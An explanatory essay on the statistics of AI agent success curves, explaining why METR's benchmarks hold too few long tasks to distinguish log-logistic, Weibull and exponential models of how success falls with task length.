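# Why too few long tasks leave the decline of AI agent success hard to model

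## Success curves, task length and the three candidate shapes

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, read the results and keep working until it submits an answer. Agents succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. Researchers describe this decline with a success curve, S(t), which is the probability that a given agent completes a task that takes a skilled person time t. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person four hours. Curves that match this rate and fit the existing data about equally well predict success rates from roughly one in a thousand to one in eight on tasks that take forty hours, a full working week. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers test agents, contain very few tasks anywhere near that long, so their results provide little evidence about which prediction is right.

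This case resembles a real one. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, made most of the measurements in this field. In a January note on the limits of those measurements, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks about 4 hours 49 minutes long, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. As agents improve, the untested part of the curve starts at longer task lengths, but its shape is still in question.

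### How METR builds a success curve

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics processor, takes eight hours. Each task is one coherent piece of work. According to METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side.

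Kwa and colleagues measured task length by timing professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, these people worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. A task's length, or human time, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). The geometric mean suits these data because completion times for one task spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimated its length. Seven research-engineering tasks are rated at a fixed eight hours, and an agent passes one of them if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

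Leaving out the failed human attempts was a judgement call. Many people failed because they lacked the right expertise, got bored, or gave up early when the payment scheme made it worth moving on, and these reasons do not apply to an agent. But counting only successes biases the ratings downwards, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, and the bias is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeed.

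Human time measures how much work a task contains, and the method does not depend on how long the agent takes. According to METR, agents that finish a two-hour task usually do so several times faster than a person would.

Each agent then attempts each task several times: about eight runs in the original study, six in METR's current procedure. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a threshold at a level that represents human performance. The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and fails, separately for each agent:

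S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting procedure picks the h and β that make the observed results most probable. Tasks come in families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that solves one tends to solve the others. So each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, which keeps a large family from dominating the fit.

Here h is the 50% horizon, the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is h · (1/4)^(1/β) for this curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the first version of the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

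The 50% and 80% horizons are read from the same curve with two adjustable numbers, so they are not separate measurements. METR's January note points out that an agent that improves only at tasks well beyond its 50% horizon can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, even though it has become no worse at any task, because the improvement flattens the whole fitted curve. The same rigidity makes extrapolation easy and dangerous. Once tasks of ordinary length have fixed h and β, the formula gives a success rate for tasks of forty hours, or four hundred, whether or not anyone has tried such a task.

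A 50% success rate could also mean either that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR reports a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the apparent chance in the curve therefore comes from differences between tasks.

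All this assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for the agent. When they aren't, a time horizon means little. The relationship is strong on METR's own software tasks, but it is weaker for questions about videos. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which compares several fields, reports that a video's length is a poor guide to whether a model can answer questions about it, probably because a longer video does not require more steps of reasoning.

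### Three curves and the pictures behind them

METR's formula is one of three that researchers have proposed for these data. The three are easier to compare using the hazard, a term from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines run. The hazard at t is the rate of failure at that point if there has been no earlier failure, or −S′(t)/S(t) in symbols. Here t is measured in human time, so a hazard of 1% per minute means that an agent that has completed the first hour's worth of a task has about a 1% chance of failing in the next minute's worth.

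The exponential curve, S(t) = 2^(−t/h), has a constant hazard. Ord (2025) proposed it for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which treats a task as a long series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. If the steps are independent and equally risky, their success probabilities multiply. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 50% horizon h then behaves like a radioactive half-life, because however far the agent has come, it has an even chance of getting through another h of work without failing. How the task is divided also makes no difference, so one sixty-minute task is exactly as hard as six ten-minute tasks in a row.

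Ord's main argument for this curve was that it is simpler, with one adjustable number where METR's has two. Agents' ability to recover from mistakes does not by itself rule out a constant hazard, because the curve requires only that fatal mistakes, those the agent does not repair, arrive at a steady rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 12 of 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 consisted of repeating an action that had already failed, against 2 of 32 for the later model o1, which suggests that recovery has improved. Ord presented the constant-hazard model as roughly true, a baseline from which to measure departures.

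METR's own curve, the log-logistic, is based on item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised tests. The theory gives each candidate an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. Kwa and colleagues greatly simplified this by setting a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time, instead of inferring it from who solves the task. A long task is therefore modelled as a hard question, not as a process that unfolds over time. Under this model, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) are (h/t)^β, so every doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor, 2^β.

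Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* derives the same formula by supposing that a long task is hard mainly because it is more likely to contain one very hard subtask. In this model, the task is assigned b random numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and the agent is assigned a numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its highest number exceeds the task's highest. Each number is equally likely to be the highest of all, so the probability of success is a/(a + b). If b is proportional to human time, this gives the log-logistic curve with β equal to 1. Hilton concedes that the model leaves out failures on the easier subtasks. In reply, Ord thought it more natural to have the agent face subtasks of varying difficulty one after another, and added that he expected something better to replace his own constant hazard model eventually.

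The third candidate is the Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), which lets the hazard drift as the task proceeds. Gus Hamilton fitted it to METR's data. Hamilton (2026) argues that constant hazards are rare elsewhere: people die at high rates in infancy, then at very low rates for decades, then at rising ones. With κ above 1 the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. With κ below 1 it falls, so that an agent which has survived the opening stretch of a task becomes progressively safer. At κ = 1 the curve is the exponential again. (Hamilton writes the formula with a scale λ in place of h; the two are related by h = λ · (ln 2)^(1/κ).)

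| Curve | S(t) | Hazard at t | Effect on a small success rate of doubling t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^(−t/h) | ln 2 / h, the same at every length | squares it |
| Weibull | 2^(−(t/h)^κ) | κ · ln 2 · (t/h)^κ / t | raises it to the power 2^κ |
| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) | close to β/t when t is far above h | divides it by about 2^β |

The last column shows why the log-logistic has the heaviest long tail, meaning that it leaves the most success on tasks far longer than h. Its hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, faster than that of any Weibull curve, so S(t) falls only as a power of t. If an agent's success rate has dropped to 1% at some length, doubling that length lowers it to 0.01% under the exponential, about 0.09% under a Weibull with κ = 0.6, and about 0.55% under a log-logistic with β = 0.87. Under the log-logistic, another doubling would again remove a little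 under half of what remains. The log-logistic is only certain to be the highest curve at extreme lengths, because a Weibull with a small enough κ can stay above it well past h.

### Two scales for the same slope

Published values of the log-logistic slope come on two scales, and authors often use β for both. METR's software fits the curve against the base-2 logarithm of human time, so its slope is the change in log-odds per doubling of task length. METR reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on its software tasks. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts this to the natural-logarithm scale used in this section, where 0.6 becomes about 0.87.

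Two checks confirm the conversion. First, a slope of 0.6 per doubling divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or 1.82, each time task length doubles, and 2^0.87 is also 1.82. Second, β = 0.87 puts the 80% horizon at a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with the finding of Kwa and colleagues that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter. Mistakenly using 0.6 for β would put it at a tenth. The error matters more for tasks much longer than h. At ten times h, the mistaken slope gives a success rate of 20%, while the correct one gives 12%.

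Hilton lists each AI model's slope on both scales. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw slope of 0.70 converts to 1.01, and GPT-4o's 0.57 converts to 0.82. Across all the AI models, the converted slopes range from 0.71 to 1.13. His contest of random draws implies a converted slope of exactly 1. Most models fall below that, and he attributes this to noise in the measured task lengths, which flattens a fitted curve.

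### The curve across tasks and the process within one

A success curve combines results from many different tasks, each of one fixed length, so it doesn't show the same task at one hour and again at four. We can read the hazard at four hours as the risk an agent runs in the fourth hour of a task only if we assume that a task that takes a person t minutes behaves like one common failure process that runs for t minutes and then stops. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) states this assumption explicitly.

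Even with that assumption, differences between tasks can look like a change in hazard within each task. Suppose an agent meets equal numbers of harder and easier tasks. Its half-life is two hours on the harder tasks and ten on the easier ones, and its hazard is constant within every task. The pooled success rate is 50% at four hours, just like that of the agent at the start of this section. At forty hours the agent fails practically all the harder tasks but still completes about 6% of the easier ones, so the pooled rate is about 3%. A single exponential through the same point at four hours gives 0.1%. From the pooled curve alone, the agent's hazard would appear to fall as a task goes on.

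Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. A year later, after Hamilton's Weibull fits gave κ below 1, he changed his mind about the constant hazard and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate falls during a task. Zhao objects that the fits cannot show this. Suppose all tasks share one Weibull-shaped hazard and differ only in a multiplier for difficulty, whose spread is the same at every length. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β is then compatible with any within-task shape parameter from β upwards. At the typical β of 0.87, the hazard could fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply and still produce the same success curve. Testing more tasks of every length would therefore make the curve more precise without showing how the hazard changes during a task.

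Knowing the process by which agents fail within a task would not be enough to determine the success curve. Even if every task had a constant hazard, success at forty hours would still depend on how widely the hazards differ from task to task, and on whether forty-hour tasks resemble shorter ones. The curve and the process are therefore separate questions. Someone deciding whether to hand an agent a week-long project needs to know the curve at lengths nobody has tested, and only results on long tasks can check it. The process matters more to someone trying to make agents fail less, and evidence on it has to come from repeated runs of the same task or from experiments that change a task's length while holding its content fixed.

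## How many long tasks the benchmarks contain

METR has enlarged its task suite once since the original study. The 2025 suite held 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six are single-step jobs lasting seconds, which METR wrote to measure models as weak as GPT-2. Another 97 come from HCAST, a benchmark of software, cybersecurity, machine-learning and reasoning tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are the research-engineering tasks with the fixed eight-hour rating, which make up the benchmark RE-Bench. In January, METR (2026) announced a second version, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15 tasks, for a total of 228.

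| Human time | 2025 suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Under 1 minute | 66 | 66 |
| 8 hours or longer | 14 | 31 |
| 8 hours or longer and baselined | 6 | 5 |
| Over 30 hours | 0 | 0 |

The update more than doubled the number of tasks that take 8 hours or longer, but few of them take much longer than that. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, which leaves 26 that take between 8 and 16 hours. The suite has no forty-hour tasks, the length at which the candidate curves disagree by a factor of about a hundred.

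The 2025 suite also had few tasks of middle length. In *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, the user shash42 counted 14 tasks between one and four hours. Including the 14 tasks of eight hours or more, at least 28 of the suite's 170 tasks were an hour or longer.

Most of the long tasks also lack a measured length. Only 5 of the 31 are baselined, meaning that METR timed people on them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of all 228 tasks, or about 66, have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Since 26 of those are long tasks, about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks have no usable measurement. That is roughly one in five, compared with more than four in five of the long tasks.

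METR does not name the five baselined tasks, but they are probably from RE-Bench, which has exactly five tasks left in the suite. The eight hours listed for those tasks are a fixed working period, not a measured completion time. On HCAST, METR paid people for at most eight hours per task, so a measured time well above eight hours could hardly arise there. If the five baselined tasks are the RE-Bench ones, no task of eight hours or more has a length that comes from timing someone until they finished.

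Other benchmarks with recorded human times have even fewer long tasks, or long tasks of a single length. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real faults in large open-source programs. Annotators sorted its tasks into four bands by how long an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code would need, and the top band, over four hours, contains three tasks. To plot those three, Kwa and colleagues assumed that the band ends at 16 hours and rated each task at eight. They also timed people on six of the benchmark's tasks, none from the top band. RE-Bench consists entirely of long tasks, but all have the same eight-hour rating, so the slope of a success curve can't be estimated from RE-Bench alone.

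### Why more runs do not make up for missing tasks

Each agent attempts each task six to eight times, so the 31 long tasks yield around 200 passes and fails per agent. These provide less information than 200 independent results would, because an agent's runs on the same task usually all pass or all fail. Across 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs agreed in 83% of agent-task pairs. Some agreement is inevitable, since agents almost always pass very easy tasks and fail very hard ones. But if runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right success probabilities, all the runs would agree in only about 60% of pairs.

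A standard formula from survey sampling gives the cost of this agreement. Suppose an agent's true success rate at some length is p, and researchers estimate it from T tasks with n runs each. If two runs on the same task have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p)/T · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Extra runs shrink only the second term in the brackets. The first term stays, however large n becomes, and only more tasks reduce it.

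At around two hours, GPT-5's tasks split evenly between those it always passes, those it always fails and those with mixed results. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, ρ, the correlation between runs on the same task, is two-thirds. The 2025 suite has 14 tasks between one and four hours long. With this correlation, running each of the 14 once gives a standard error of 13.4 percentage points for the estimated success rate. Six runs on each reduce it to 11.4, and no number of runs can reduce it below 10.9. If runs were independent, 84 of them would give 5.5. Doubling the number of tasks and running each once gives 9.4, which is lower than any number of runs on the original 14 could give.

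Testing more agents does not solve the problem either, because they all face the same tasks and tend to succeed on the same ones. The average correlation between models in the original study was about 0.73. If the few long tasks in a suite are easy for their length, every agent's horizon will be overestimated. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the growth of horizons over time more than the horizon of any single model. This is reasonable because a shared error largely cancels when models are compared with each other. Comparing models helps less with the shape of the success curve, because easy long tasks would flatten every agent's curve in the same way.

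Tasks in the same family also provide overlapping evidence. The 228 tasks fall into 79 families of one to 20 tasks each. METR's confidence intervals account for this by resampling the families first, then the tasks within them, then the runs, which is one reason the intervals are so wide.

### How far a few tasks can move a horizon

*How to game the METR plot*, the post that counted 14 tasks, uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its example. The model solved about 60% (±15 points) of the tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR's estimate of its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours. According to the post, most of those six were cybersecurity contests in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The post suggests, without direct evidence, that Anthropic may have limited the model's training in these skills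 because they are dangerous.

Six failures in six tasks are weak evidence about the success rate. If the agent always passes or always fails each task, and the six tasks are independent, a true success rate as high as 39% is compatible with six failures at the 95% level. If the contests are so alike that the six tasks amount to three independent ones, the limit rises to 63%. METR's own curve for the model gives a success rate of about 26% in the middle of that range of task lengths, and at that rate the agent would fail all six tasks about one time in six. The model also completed some tasks longer than four hours, which would be unlikely if length alone had caused its failures at two hours.

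The 59-minute figure rests on more than 14 tasks, because the logistic fit uses all 170. Results on ten-minute tasks help to place the point where the curve crosses 50%, but only because the formula links distant parts of the curve. One commenter on the post re-estimated the horizons from nearby tasks alone, with no formula for the whole curve, and got a similar trend over the years with somewhat wider intervals. So the trend does not depend on the formula, but some of the precision of each estimate does. Because the fit gains that precision by assuming the curve's shape, it cannot also be used as evidence for that shape.

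The post's second worry, which its title refers to, is that a developer could train a model on problems similar to METR's. The HCAST paper describes every task, and most of those lasting between one and a half and three and a half hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs. There are so few tasks in this range that one or two extra successes would lengthen the horizon noticeably. The post argues that METR's tasks overlap with what developers train for because developers care about these skills anyway, and it does not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. One of the original study's authors disagreed with parts of the post but said that overlooking the limited number and spread of tasks was one of the main ways people read too much into time horizons. METR conceded in its January note on limitations that the dataset's size had been fine at first but was becoming a problem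 because it had too few tasks longer than two hours.

The change of suite in January gave a more direct test. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, which shared many tasks with the old one. The estimate for GPT-5 still rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes, and that for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR had also moved to new software for running the agents, but attributed most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, which is consistent with METR's stated uncertainty. The additional long tasks reduced the uncertainty at the upper end. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

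The horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a result that depends on a handful of tasks. About 15% of the suite is public and could have been in a model's training data. METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks in its March note on modelling choices. The 50% horizon moved by 5 to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

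The exclusion removes 34 tasks: one of the seconds-long tasks, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. Removing the RE-Bench tasks caused almost all of the drop. Opus 4.5 had passed one of the five RE-Bench tasks in every run and succeeded 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time on the other four. Opus 4.6 scored 86% on one of those four and 100% on the other three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. RE-Bench tasks ask for the best possible score on some measure, such as a program's speed, and METR noted that Opus 4.6 seems strong at optimisation generally. METR considered the high scores legitimate and the drop an example of how much a few tasks can affect the result.

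If METR is right about that, each figure is the horizon for a particular mix of tasks, and neither is a mistake. Five of the 31 long tasks in the full suite come from RE-Bench, while none in the private part do. We can't tell from the results which mix better represents day-long work in general, and Opus 4.6's horizon differs by nearly five hours between the two.

### The ceiling in 2026

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its 50% horizon to be "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described this as the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks. According to The Decoder, METR explained that only five tasks in its suite are that long, which makes measurements in this range unstable. METR thinks the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from current ones, but not well enough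 for precise comparisons or extrapolation.

With only five tasks, an agent that solved three would have a true success rate somewhere between 15% and 95%, even if the tasks were independent. The 55-hour upper limit for Mythos Preview is nearly twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes from the fitted formula alone, with no results at or near that length to support it.

METR added the Mythos figure to its page of current estimates on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present suite. In September, that was still the last entry in the page's log, and the page still listed Time Horizon 1.1 as the current version. It had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it has limited capacity and skips some releases, so the missing estimates do not show that these models were too capable for the suite to measure.

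The suite's long tasks extend much further past the 50% horizon of weaker agents than of stronger ones. Thirty hours is about thirty times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but less than six times that of Opus 4.5, two and a half times that of Opus 4.6, and less than twice that of Mythos Preview. A task at ten times Opus 4.6's horizon would take a person 120 hours, or three working weeks. Evidence about success far beyond the 50% horizon can therefore come only from weaker agents, and applying it to stronger ones requires assuming that the success curve keeps its shape as agents improve.

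### Why long tasks are scarce

The benchmarks contain few long tasks partly because developers, including METR, mostly write tasks that current models fail but future models might manage in one or two years. When METR assembled the 2025 suite, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and 14 tasks of eight hours or more seemed like enough. METR estimated in its January note that horizons then grew about sixfold in nine months. It also said that it had done the least work needed for a robust result, because building tasks and timing people on them were both very expensive.

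Much of the expense is skilled people's time. For the 2025 suite, people made 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286. They also made 249 attempts at tasks that take only seconds and succeeded in 236. All the attempts together took 2,529 hours, almost none of it on the seconds-long tasks. Each success on an HCAST or RE-Bench task therefore took an average of almost nine hours of professional work, including failed attempts, although the great majority of these tasks take less than eight hours.

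Measured times are harder to get for long tasks, because often fewer than half of the human attempts succeed. METR typically pays for about four attempts per task. If each has a one-in-four chance of success, all four fail about a third of the time, and the task's length has to be estimated rather than measured. These estimates add errors of their own, which matter most for the longest tasks. Calculated in the same way as for agents, the 50% horizon of METR's own paid professionals was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low, since the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early. Even if it understates human ability, the figure shows that the arrangement was poorly suited to timing day-long work.

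METR included a task in the 2025 suite only if somebody had completed it at least once. Some tasks had been completed only by METR's own staff or under looser conditions, so those completion times can't be used as baselines. The requirement guards against impossible tasks, but it also means that somebody has to finish a thirty-hour task before METR can include it.

Scoring also limits the number of long tasks. A program marks every task in METR's suite, so each task needs a result that can be checked automatically. A program can easily check whether an agent has found a hidden piece of text or made a script faster. For realistic work over days or weeks, the criteria for success are often so complex that a person has to do the marking. Kwa and colleagues rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. The average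 task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen.

People can score results by hand, but they need to know the work. In a small side experiment, Kwa and colleagues had agents attempt five real issues from one of METR's own software projects and asked people to score the results. Scores from different project maintainers correlated at 88 to 91%, while those from outside contractors correlated at only 50 to 60%. Maintainers took about three and a half minutes to score each result, on issues that had mostly taken them 5 to 20 minutes to fix. A week's work would take far longer to score, and every new agent would add six more attempts per task.

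Automatic scoring can also be unreliable. The 15 tasks that METR dropped in January, and many of the 53 that it revised, had confusing instructions, faulty scoring code or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. A loophole in one of 66 tasks that take seconds has little effect on the results, but a loophole in one of the five tasks of 16 hours or more could raise an agent's success rate on tasks of that length from below 50% to above it.

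These pressures also shape the long tasks that exist. Very few tasks in the 2025 suite can be ruined by a single mistake, partly because such tasks would need more human attempts before anyone completed them. All of METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. Long tasks that are cheap enough to build and time are therefore probably more forgiving than long work in general. A success curve fitted to them may fall more slowly than one for the week-long projects that people would hand to an agent.

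## Where the curves agree and where they separate

This example shows how long a task must be for an agent's result on it to favour one curve over another. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and its true success curve is either a log-logistic with β = 0.8, a Weibull that is equally steep at 4 hours, or the exponential. The figures below are illustrative calculations from these curves, not findings from any study.

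A slope of 0.8 is realistic. Zhao uses it for an illustrative curve, and published horizons imply similar values. For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The formula for the 80% horizon then gives a β of 0.81.

### Matching the curves at the 50% horizon

Two curves that cross 50% at the same length can still differ in steepness there, and tasks of ordinary length are enough to measure that. To isolate the difference that only unusual lengths can reveal, the Weibull needs the same slope at h as the log-logistic. If steepness is the change in S per unit of ln t, the two slopes are:

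- log-logistic: −β · S(1 − S), which is −β/4 at h
- Weibull: −κ · ln 2 · (t/h)^κ · S, which is −κ · ln 2 / 2 at h

Setting these equal gives κ = β/(2 ln 2), or about 0.721β. For β = 0.8, κ is 0.577, close to the fitted values for AI agents, which Ord says cluster around 0.6.

The exponential has no adjustable slope, so its steepness at h is always ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35, compared with 0.20 for the other two curves in this example. A log-logistic would need a β of 1.39 to be as steep, but the highest β in Hilton's list of AI models was 1.13.

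| Human time | Multiple of h | Log-logistic | Weibull | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1/16 | 90.2% | 86.9% | 95.8% |
| 1 hour | 1/4 | 75.2% | 73.2% | 84.1% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 36.5% | 35.6% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 24.8% | 21.4% | 6.3% |
| 32 hours | 8 | 15.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| 64 hours | 16 | 9.8% | 3.2% | 0.0015% |

For tasks of one to eight hours, the log-logistic and Weibull curves stay within about two percentage points of each other. They meet at h, and the Weibull is lower on both sides. The exponential predicts the highest success rate for short tasks and by far the lowest for long ones.

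For 64-hour tasks, the gap between the log-logistic and Weibull curves is still small in percentage points, but the log-logistic predicts three times as many successes. The gap also matters a good deal to someone choosing which tasks to hand over, since the agent's success rate falls to 10% at 62 hours under the log-logistic, 32 hours under the Weibull and 13 hours under the exponential.

### How many long tasks would tell the curves apart

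Suppose researchers test the agent once on each of n independent tasks of the same length. One curve predicts a success rate p and another predicts q. To reject the first curve when the second is true, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they need approximately

n = [(1.96 · √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 · √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

The table below takes the log-logistic as the curve to reject.

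| Human time | Tasks needed if the Weibull is true | Tasks needed if the exponential is true |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (2h) | 21,000 | 130 |
| 16 hours (4h) | 1,200 | 30 |
| 32 hours (8h) | 270 | 25 |
| 64 hours (16h) | 120 | 35 |

Ruling out the log-logistic in favour of the Weibull takes hundreds of tasks at lengths for which METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has none. At 16 hours, it takes about 1,200 tasks, and the suite has only five of that length or more. Ruling out the Weibull in favour of the log-logistic takes somewhat fewer, about 230 tasks at 32 hours and 80 at 64.

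The exponential is much easier to test. It predicts a success rate of about 1 in 65,000 on 64-hour tasks, so a single success would almost rule it out, unless that success came from a scoring loophole.

The existing long tasks could provide moderate evidence to distinguish the exponential from the log-logistic, but little to distinguish the Weibull from the log-logistic. We can treat the 26 tasks between 8 and 16 hours as 11-hour tasks and the five longer ones as 22-hour tasks, using the approximate geometric midpoints of their ranges. If the agent tries each task once, the log-logistic predicts 8.9 successes, the Weibull 8.1 and the exponential 3.8. The number of successes would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The exponential's prediction is therefore two standard deviations from the log-logistic's, while the Weibull's is less than a third of a standard deviation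 away.

GPT-5's runs on the same task have a correlation of two-thirds, which limits how much repeated runs can help. Six runs per task would lower the number of tasks needed at 32 hours from 270 to about 195, and no number of additional runs could lower it below 180. If the tasks were similar, researchers would need more of them. For example, with families of three tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between tasks in the same family, they would need about 540 instead of 270.

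### What changes when the curves are refitted

These numbers are still too low because they were calculated as if h and the slope were known exactly. In practice, researchers estimate both from the agent's results, separately for each type of curve, so each curve can be fitted to look more like the other.

Suppose the log-logistic in the example is the true curve, and someone chooses the Weibull that matches it at one hour and at 16 hours. This Weibull has κ = 0.572 and a 50% horizon of 4.7 hours, and it stays within about three percentage points of the true curve between those two lengths. At 32 hours, it predicts 12.6% success, compared with 15.9% for the log-logistic and 10.0% for the example's original Weibull. Because the gap from the log-logistic is smaller, telling the two curves apart takes about 880 tasks at 32 hours instead of 270, and about 210 at 64 hours instead of 120.

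The exponential lacks this flexibility. To match the log-logistic's 24.8% at 16 hours, it needs a 50% horizon of about 8 hours. It then predicts 71% success on four-hour tasks, but the agent completes only half of them.

Uncertainty about h can completely hide the difference if researchers look at only one task length. A log-logistic with a 50% horizon of about two hours predicts 10% success at 32 hours, as does the original Weibull with a horizon of four hours. According to METR's January note, the error in a horizon is usually about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the confidence intervals widen by another 14% once they include uncertainty in the human times. Researchers could therefore infer little about the shape of the curve from a 10% success rate on 32-hour tasks alone.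 They would also need enough tasks around two to four hours to establish where the curve crosses 50%.

### The 99% horizon

Much work is worth delegating only if the agent almost never fails, so the short-task end of the curve matters too. In the example, the 99% horizon is 46 seconds under the log-logistic, 9 seconds under the Weibull and about three and a half minutes under the exponential. These horizons differ by a factor of 22, even though all three curves give the agent a 50% chance of success at four hours.

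The Weibull's 99% horizon is about a fifth of the log-logistic's here, while Ord gives one twentieth from curves fitted to METR's data. The ratio depends heavily on the slopes. With κ = 0.6 and a shared 50% horizon, a ratio of one twentieth requires a β of about 1.13, while the typical β of 0.87 gives about one sixth. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but his main conclusion is that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

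That conclusion would hold even if everyone agreed on the log-logistic. Changing β from 0.8 to 0.87 raises the example's 99% horizon from 46 seconds to 73. A small rate of unexplained failures has a larger effect. In its March note on modelling choices, METR tried multiplying the whole curve by 0.995, so that the agent fails at least one task in 200 however easy the tasks are. It based this on research showing that people fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100. In the example, this changes the 50% horizon by only three minutes but cuts the 99% horizon to 19 seconds. If the agent fails one trivial task in 100, it has no 99% horizon.

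Distinguishing the curves using easy tasks would also require many of them. For 46-second tasks, the log-logistic predicts 99% success and the Weibull 97.5%. Telling these apart takes around 500 independent tasks, while METR's suite has 66 that take less than a minute. Hamilton considered failure rates of around 0.01% and estimated that more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks would be necessary. The formula above gives a similar figure, about 17,000, for distinguishing a failure rate of 0.05% from one of 0.01%.

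In its January note, METR asks for fewer tasks, about 300 highly diverse ones in each band of task length. An agent has to pass roughly that many independent tasks without a failure to rule out a 1% failure rate at the 95% confidence level. So 300 tasks could show whether an agent reaches 99% success at a given length, but could not reliably distinguish between two curves that predict 99% and 97.5%.

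The tasks also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them are broken, even a perfect agent scores 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. Diversity is just as important, because a set of similar tasks could leave out the kind the agent fails at in real use.

For these reasons, METR does not report a 99% horizon on its page of current estimates. It expects the true figure to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons. That could be right under any of the curves, because if the slope stays the same as agents improve, the 99% horizon remains a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. In the example, that fraction is about 1/310 for the log-logistic, 1/1,500 for the Weibull and 1/69 for the exponential, so knowing the growth rate would not make the 99% horizon itself any less uncertain.

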